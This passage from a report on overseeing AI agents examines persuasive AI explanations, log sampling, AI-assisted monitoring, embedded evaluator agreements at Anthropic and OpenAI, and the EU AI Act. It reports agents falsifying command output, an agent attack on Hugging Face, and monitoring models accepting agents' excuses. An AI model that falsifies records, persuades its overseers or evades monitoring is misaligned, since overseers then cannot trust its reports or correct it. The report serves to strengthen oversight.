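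Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the debaters moved people by about 8 points and the AI by about 13. No individual human persuader in these experiments reliably did better than the AI. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, while conversations with AI raised it by about 21 pence.

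The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

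The participants were members of the public discussing politics. They had no logs to consult and were not responsible for reaching the right answer. A trained monitor discussing a specific event could be harder to persuade. But knowing more about an issue gave participants only limited protection. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, and an agent that is only explaining its work may be less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion, but they did not test any.

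Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would come too late to help a monitor who grades an agent the day after talking to it.

He could protect himself by writing down a provisional grade before the conversation. If he then changes it, he should have to cite the log entry that changed his mind, so that an eloquent explanation alone is not enough. Limiting the length of the agent's answers would also help. If checking one claim takes five minutes, checking 37 takes about three hours and checking 12 takes one hour. Short answers would not protect him completely, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as trained debaters.

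A monitor who refused to talk to the agents at all would miss useful explanations, and their arguments might still reach him. If the operator asked an agent to draft her reply to a bad grade, the monitor would receive a long, well-informed defence in her name, and might trust it more because he knows her.

### What a less capable monitor can still check

Checking a piece of work can be much easier than doing it. Suppose an agent rewrites a billing program so that it runs ten times faster. A monitor who could never have found the method can still run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 bills and compare the totals. If the totals differ, the monitor knows something is wrong without having to understand the code.

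He learns less from matching totals, because an agent could have introduced a flaw that appears only on the last day of a leap year. A test in the METR investigation had a similar limit. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the analysis agents helped build a method for estimating the times. The researchers tested it by hiding about 139,000 known timestamps and comparing them with the estimates. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known timestamps tended to be close together, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimation was easy. A monitor should likewise ask whether his check covers the cases that worry him.

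Sampling helps with volume. In the same investigation, a small sample exposed a large gap in the researchers' transcripts that nobody could have found by reading. To check whether OpenAI had given them most of the relevant transcripts, the researchers drew 100 messages at random during their second visit. They found that 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale, estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity, and provided many more transcripts. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the analysis agents traced 93 to the exact action and probably identified the agent behind six others.

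However, a sample is good at finding common problems and bad at finding rare ones. If a share *f* of all changes is bad and the monitor examines *n* of them at random, the chance that he sees at least one bad change is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

He can examine about 200 changes in 33 hours at ten minutes each. If 100 of the week's 10,000 changes are bad, he has an 87% chance of seeing at least one, but if only one is bad, his chance of seeing it is 2%. Sampling can show whether the agents often take shortcuts with passwords, but the company needs something like the automatic holds to catch the single change that exposes the billing records.

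The monitor can also look at patterns instead of judging each decision. In the hiring and lending experiment, the professionals with the generic AI made more than 5,700 choices. Few of those choices would have looked like discrimination on their own, because there is usually some reason to prefer one applicant to another. Someone who only counted the men and women chosen could have seen the bias without knowing anything about recruitment. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing how often and why people override an AI's advice. Someone other than the person who overrides it should do that review.

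The monitor can review much of the operator's conduct without being a better programmer than the agents. He can see that she approved a release two minutes after a failed test, gave an agent access to a server that its task did not require, or relabelled a run. If she ignored 30 alerts in a month, he can ask her why. He can judge these actions much more reliably than he can judge the agents' code.

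A careful operator can be in charge of agents that nobody understands, so her good conduct is only weak evidence that the agents are behaving well. In that case, the monitor should tell the board that he could judge only the operator.

The other drawback is that the monitor depends on the records. In at least 96 of the transcripts that METR's researchers examined, or about 7%, agents had made the result of a command look different from what happened. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. Their earlier search for deception had missed the practice entirely. So somebody should compare a few of the software company's log entries with what happened on the servers, even if nobody can alter the logs afterwards.

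### Whose model reads the logs?

These methods reduce how much the monitor has to read, but with 400 agents he will probably still need AI to do some of the reading. He then has to trust another system that may also outperform him, even if the operator has no control over it.

METR's researchers used a model that belonged to OpenAI, the company they were investigating. OpenAI paid for the computing, raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off safety filters that had at first hindered the analysis. METR describes OpenAI as very forthcoming, but a less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation by refusing to raise the limit. The board committee should therefore pay for a monitor's tools from its own budget and have its own account with its own limits.

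The monitor's choice of model also matters, because a model may too readily accept the reasoning of agents that run on the same model. The researchers saw this when their analysis agents accepted the excuses of the agents they were reading about. Asking the same model again doesn't provide much of a second opinion. In the case of the malicious change, the second reading was even more lenient than the first.

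A model from another developer would avoid some of this, but the software company would have to send that developer logs that might contain hospital records. The committee could instead keep the logs private by running a freely available model on its own computers, though that model might be less capable than the agents it reviews.

A second model helps only if it catches violations that the first misses. If each model misses 20% of violations and their errors are unrelated, about 4% will get past both. If they make exactly the same errors, 20% will. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between, and the board can find it only by testing the models together.

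Someone also has to check that the tool works. The developer's own test results help, but the developer wants to sell the model and hasn't tested it on billing logs. The committee can plant violations and count how many the tool finds, just as it does with the monitor. The planted violations should be varied and realistic, because a tool that does well on familiar cases may miss a new kind of breach, and a capable model might recognise violations that look artificial.

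The monitor has to read some of the logs that the tool has cleared. If he reads only what it flags, he will learn about its false alarms but not about the violations it missed. If he reads 50 randomly chosen cleared cases in a week and finds no violations, as many as 6% of all cleared cases could still contain violations, because at that rate a sample of 50 would come up clean about 5% of the time. If he does this for 40 weeks and all 2,000 cases are clean, the same reasoning lowers the limit to about 0.15%.

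This assumes that he would recognise a violation if he read one, which can be tested by planting violations. It also assumes that the tool and the agents stay the same. If the developer replaces either model in week 20, most of what he has learned about the tool's reliability may no longer apply, and he has to start counting again.

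## What have AI companies agreed to with their embedded evaluators?

The software company's board can choose its monitor and pay for his tools. No comparable body does this for the outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI. The companies choose the evaluators and negotiate with them over what they may see and publish. The resulting terms differ widely, although the chief executives of both companies made much the same promise in September 2026.

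### From reading reports to a desk in the office

AI safety researchers discussed embedded evaluators on online forums before any company agreed to have them. One suggestion was for a METR employee to sit inside a company and observe its processes, which would take less work than a full evaluation. A METR staff member wrote that METR was limited more by companies' willingness to share access than by its own capacity. METR also worried about giving people the false impression that it already oversaw the companies.

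Access then grew in steps. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft critique by an internal team, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. METR tested their internal models and wrote each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but METR said they had no editorial control over that version.

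Terms could also get tighter. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research worked with OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. Reuters reported that they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, and the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

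The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face took place in the same weeks. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. Evaluators seldom admit this so openly. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has some reason to be gentle with it, even if the company never asks for gentle treatment.

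The attack also strengthened the case for letting outsiders in earlier. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three reasons why late tests are insufficient. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its release. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of the model. And a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test.

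On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The first of his three steps was embedded evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, each leading developer would give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them.

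So the evaluators would watch the operators as well as the AI, as the monitor in the software company does. Anthropic promised to take this step whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Employee-like access is a vague term, because employees who train models see very different things from employees who sell them.

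### The argument over publication

Amodei said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

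The two accounts differ less than they seem to. A company that may remove anything confidential from a report, and also decides what is confidential, has a good deal of control over the report without rejecting it. Reuters saw a contract of the kind that AI companies already use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. Evaluators may work for several competing developers, and attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

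A trade secret can also be evidence of danger. Suppose a developer finds that its agents have halved the time it needs to train a new model. An evaluator could tell the public that more capable models may arrive sooner than expected without revealing how the agents saved the time, which competitors would like to know. But readers would then have little means of checking the evaluator's claim.

One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. This might prevent theft, but it would discourage staff from speaking frankly. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because so few people are qualified, this rule would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and leave fewer able to compare developers. METR's own proposal of 14 October included private interviews with staff, timely publication,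 and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### What METR may see and say at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models.

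Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from the evaluators. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the risk in question justifies it. METR keeps the team's work separate, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it.

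Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to redact information in narrow categories that they defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

This right to complain is valuable. If Anthropic removed a page about an incident in which an agent switched off its own monitoring, readers could still learn that a page was missing and that METR objected, though not what happened. Under the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot, they would not have learned about the removal or any objection to it.

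Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works on these terms and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. METR is the only evaluator on the highest tier, which adds employee-like access.

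Newer partners have fewer rights until they show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. That makes sense for security, but it also lets Anthropic decide who gains more freedom and when. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review, so SecureBio has to judge Anthropic's work just before Anthropic decides how much SecureBio may see next time.

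Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to tell when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. Independence means owning no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. The lowest tier doesn't give evaluators freedom to publish, so by Anthropic's own criteria it is at best a first stage.

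Anthropic compares the arrangement to stationing examiners inside large banks, because banks, like AI companies, know their own risks better than any outsider. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners get their powers from the law, whereas METR depends on an agreement that Anthropic entered voluntarily. Even with those powers, examiners at the New York Fed often deferred to the banks.

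Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people could not audit a leading AI company. He said the comparison with banks counted against Anthropic because large banks have whole teams of rotating examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the material they receive, and some of it to go unread. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had been asking for. They can both be right, because six people are too few to watch everything Anthropic does but could investigate two or three important questions fully.

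From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, an early test of openness. In a statement on redactions, which appeared in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence to show what it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

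For that study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described on 15 October, so the study cannot show how the newer rule works. It does show that readers may gain little from the absence of a veto if the evidence for a conclusion is withheld, because they then have to rely on the evaluator's reputation.

### Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR

Four weeks before the METR announcement, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture bought earlier in 2026, leads the work. Faculty will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended, and test their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Faculty's specialists are to have access comparable to an employee's and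 speak directly with staff, but that the companies were still working out the details.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's reason for paying directly, the "importance and urgency of this work", and its view that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

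Anthropic chose Faculty as its evaluator and pays for the work, as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their own auditors before the reforms there. Because Faculty is a new partner, Anthropic probably also has the right to approve its reports. Pooled funding, which Anthropic prefers in the long term, would address the payment problem, but someone other than Anthropic would also have to choose the evaluator.

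Accenture has less to fear from losing one customer than a small auditor in Gujarat did. But it intends to do similar work for other AI developers, and it may hesitate to publish something that would put them off. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" after an unfavourable report.

METR avoids this pressure by funding its own work. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Donors cover the other costs. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, after receiving contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. That is a lot of money for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff, which may find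 it harder to hire experienced evaluators than to raise funds.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments, in which each evaluator has a defined subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use. Depending on the task, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models.

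Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six of its staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, which Apollo calls *subversion*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
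- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, that poses a security risk or that it considers intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might reflect badly on the company. OpenAI also may not redact information for that reason alone, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

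The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may discuss confidential matters with, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches an Apollo researcher, Apollo must involve the company before they discuss anything substantive. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal *attestation* or Apollo can establish the fact by other means.

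Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that the software that monitors internal agents was off for a week in August. If the system's records show the gap, Apollo can report it. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. OpenAI may refuse. Apollo may then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

This rule has a sensible reason behind it. Employees misremember things and may not know the whole story, so an auditor would normally want a second source. But the company under assessment is an odd choice for that source, and asking it for an attestation may help it guess who spoke, which is the danger Chassang and Padró i Miquel analysed.

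METR's agreement covers a narrower subject but gives it more freedom within that subject. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its output. It sets its own priorities for this work and can test versions of the model from different points in the run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, still depended on agreement about its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment is less extensive than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October.

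Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether its models behave as intended. Its first assessment lasts six weeks, and the two organizations plan to follow it with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise from internal use.

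Goodfire studies what happens inside a model while it computes an answer. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is more like the work of an engineer on the operator's team than that of a monitor.

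| | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR, from donations | Anthropic | Unclear | METR takes no pay; unclear for the other two |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, privileged information or architecture | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled in September | Material on four claims, for agreed models and periods | METR: one large training run. Transluce: OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. Goodfire: the inner workings of models in training |
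| Duration | Ongoing, in Amodei's plan | Investment planned over five years | Four months | Transluce: six weeks, with eight more intended. METR and Goodfire: no end date announced |
| Contact with staff | As with a colleague | Direct, in the plan | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI | Transluce: approved researchers. Less clear for the other two |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Probably with Anthropic's approval at first | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact evidence and must attest to what staff say | After redaction; Transluce publishes nothing on internal-only models |
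| Stop power | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

The last row is the same for everyone. If METR found that a model in training was deceiving its developers, it could tell Anthropic or OpenAI and eventually the public, but the company would decide whether to continue. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. An evaluator can influence the developers' willingness but cannot require them to hold the model back.

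Publication alone may be too slow, because a report that appears weeks after a training run has ended cannot affect decisions made during the run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreement with OpenAI, warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The companies could reduce the delay by agreeing to respond to a serious warning within a day or two, and to tell the public afterwards if they went ahead against the evaluator's advice. Sponsors of clinical trials already accept similar rules.

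### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics responded within a day. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had a very narrow scope and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees help evaluators find blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams.

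OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question. OpenAI had also said in September that the two sides should agree on scope and access before an assessment begins, so it can fairly claim to have followed its published approach.

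But these agreements differ from what Altman had promised, because an employee does not need a separate agreement for each question he wants to ask. Transluce said that its assessment was not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. Zvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. Zvi's more important criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

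The assessments do cover some of what OpenAI's staff built, such as its tests and monitoring systems, but not how its managers behave when a test has a bad result. In the software company example, a monitor with the same limits would miss the relabelled run.

OpenAI may still fulfil its pledge later. It calls this a first phase, and Transluce's follow-on assessment is supposed to have broader access. A cautious start is defensible for a company that must protect valuable secrets and has never done this before. To fulfil the pledge, the second phase would have to include more staff, more records and the company's own conduct, and OpenAI has not committed to a date for that.

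The dispute reached one of the evaluators, Apollo, in early December, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote publicly that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and was treating one part of one model's training as the entire scope of the audit. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), outside experts told TechCrunch that these limits would prevent Apollo from judging credibly whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

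Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the evaluators' access, which was only initial. He said they had access to the largest training run in the company's history, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

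Neither of them named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Records of one training run could be enough to start assessing Apollo's first claim, about incentives in training. They could not support the third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because that depends on what the models did outside that run. If OpenAI opens those records for the second stage, Meinke's complaint will turn out to have been partly about timing. If it doesn't, Apollo's contract at least allows Apollo to list the questions it couldn't assess, and readers could learn something about OpenAI's openness from that list.

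Meinke was able to complain in public and, as far as anyone has reported, keep working inside OpenAI. This is mildly encouraging, because captured monitors tend not to complain publicly.

### The dismissal of three employees

Some weeks before it signed these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

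Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his description and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was about to finalize its contracts with them, which it then did.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified without the evidence from OpenAI's internal inquiry. A company must be able to dismiss someone who shares secrets with people not authorized to see them. Two of the people who dispute OpenAI's account were themselves dismissed over the alleged leak. As in Carmen Segarra's case at the New York Fed, a real breach and an unwelcome opinion could both have contributed.

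The effect on other employees depends less on who was right than on whether they know what they may say. Suppose an OpenAI engineer notices that a monitoring system misses certain agents, and wonders whether to tell the Apollo researcher at the next desk. If he isn't sure whether the company would consider this cooperation or a leak, he risks his job by speaking and loses nothing by staying silent. A written rule could remove much of this risk, for example by allowing employees to tell embedded evaluators anything about safety and requiring the evaluators to protect what they are told.

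Such a rule would help embedded evaluation more than putting another evaluator in the office, because evaluators with six weeks or four months cannot read everything and need insiders to tell them where to look.

### How independent are the evaluators?

More than 100 AI researchers set out minimum conditions for evaluators in an open letter on 18 September, which later passed 200 signatures. The letter, as quoted by AFP, calls for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Under its terms, AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on what they find. The letter also calls for broad access, independent control of findings, and protection from retaliation.

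METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting these conditions. Apollo's at OpenAI meets some of them, but OpenAI controls much of the evidence and decides who Apollo may talk to. Faculty's position is more doubtful. Under the letter's conditions, Anthropic may pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, but the two shouldn't have other significant business together. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude into large companies. Goodfire is hard to describe as an independent evaluator because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

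None of the arrangements protects evaluators much from retaliation. A company could answer their questions more slowly or decline to renew their contract. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Clubic reports a related criticism, that METR came out of the AI safety movement, to which Anthropic is closely linked. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

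METR's record offers some evidence in its favour. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the automation of AI research. METR criticised Anthropic's survey of how staff use the models for its sample size and framing, among other things, and thought Anthropic had overlooked a way research could speed up substantially. METR depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access when it published this criticism, and Anthropic gave it more access five months later.

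But one critical review cannot settle the question. People from the same movement may be strict about the dangers they all worry about, such as runaway AI research, and less alert to dangers none of them expects. They may also share an interest in showing that the dangers they worry about are real. Capture tends to develop slowly, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since October 2025. A second evaluator with a different background would be the obvious check, as the alternating state and federal supervisors were for American banks. Anthropic says it expects to work with several evaluators at once, and it could give two of them the same question without letting them discuss it.

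That requires more evaluators than exist now. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the same few evaluators are involved in nearly every arrangement. Both companies would have trouble replacing METR, which gives it some bargaining power. But if METR published something that made both withdraw their cooperation, it would lose most of its access to leading models. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, expects a lot of new investment in the field. Vals AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year. New firms will probably depend more on fees than METR does.

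The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels that can also be used to judge these arrangements. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. OpenAI's agreements look closest to the lowest level, since most have a narrow subject and some have a fixed end. METR's position at Anthropic is higher because it is meant to continue and covers the company's practices as well as its models.

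METR's access at Anthropic is still far from complete. METR sees what Anthropic's risk teams can see in the company's systems, so if a manager kept an embarrassing incident out of those systems, METR might never find out. An evaluator can reduce this risk by drawing random samples from the company's raw records, which is how METR's researchers found the gap in their transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. If evaluators had the right to take such samples at any time, without giving a reason, they could learn how much they are not seeing, and the companies would reveal few trade secrets.

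## Where do laws and public bodies require a monitor separate from the operator?

The EU requires human oversight of some AI systems, and Illinois will require outside audits of the largest developers, but neither requires a separate monitor to work alongside the operator all year. Anthropic and OpenAI let embedded evaluators in voluntarily and could stop. A law could make a separate monitor compulsory for companies that develop AI systems and for organisations that use them.

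### What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Some of these duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system, and others on the *deployer*, which uses it. The software company's coding agents would probably not count as high-risk, but an AI system that a bank uses to assess loan applicants would. The bank is the deployer, and the loan officer who works with the system is the operator.

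Providers must follow the design rules in the European Commission's *Article 14*. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system has to enable the person in charge of oversight to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

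This gives the overseer more power over the AI than the software company's monitor has, including the power to stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires the overseer to be independent of whoever runs the system. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The bank can therefore make the loan officer herself the overseer, even if her bonus grows with every loan. She may have full authority to reject the system's advice but a good financial reason never to do so. The two articles do little to ensure that the overseer has what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, the wish to reduce the risk.

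The loan officer may still get a separate monitor because of banking law. Under Article 26, a financial institution counts as having met its duty to monitor the system if it follows its industry's governance rules, and EU banking law requires larger banks to keep risk management independent of the business it checks. No equivalent rule applies to a retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants.

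The rule on automation bias also requires little, since people can know about a bias and still be influenced by it, as the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how much time the loan officer has for each application.

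The Act comes closest to requiring a second person in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system matching a face in a crowd to a name. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

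A second check adds less if both people make the same errors, as they may if they report to the same impatient superior. The Act requires the two people to check separately but lets the deployer decide whom they report to.

Article 26 does require a deployer to suspend the system and inform the authorities if it has reason to think its use of the system is creating a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A bank that hid an incident would therefore break the law. However, the people who would have to report the incident may be the ones who would suffer if they did, and automatic logs might not record a cover-up such as the software company's relabelled run.

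Recital 73 in the Act's introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly says that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that they cannot override, and should respond to the human operator. This protects people from a system that ignores its operator, but would not protect them from an operator who misuses the system.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A statement by EU governments in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Under the amending regulation the EU adopted in July 2026, systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private bank could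 therefore keep using an old, unchanged credit system without these duties.

### Designing oversight for overseers who may fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or self-interested. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Democracies hold elections and keep courts independent because officials may abuse their power, and these checks let citizens trust officials more.

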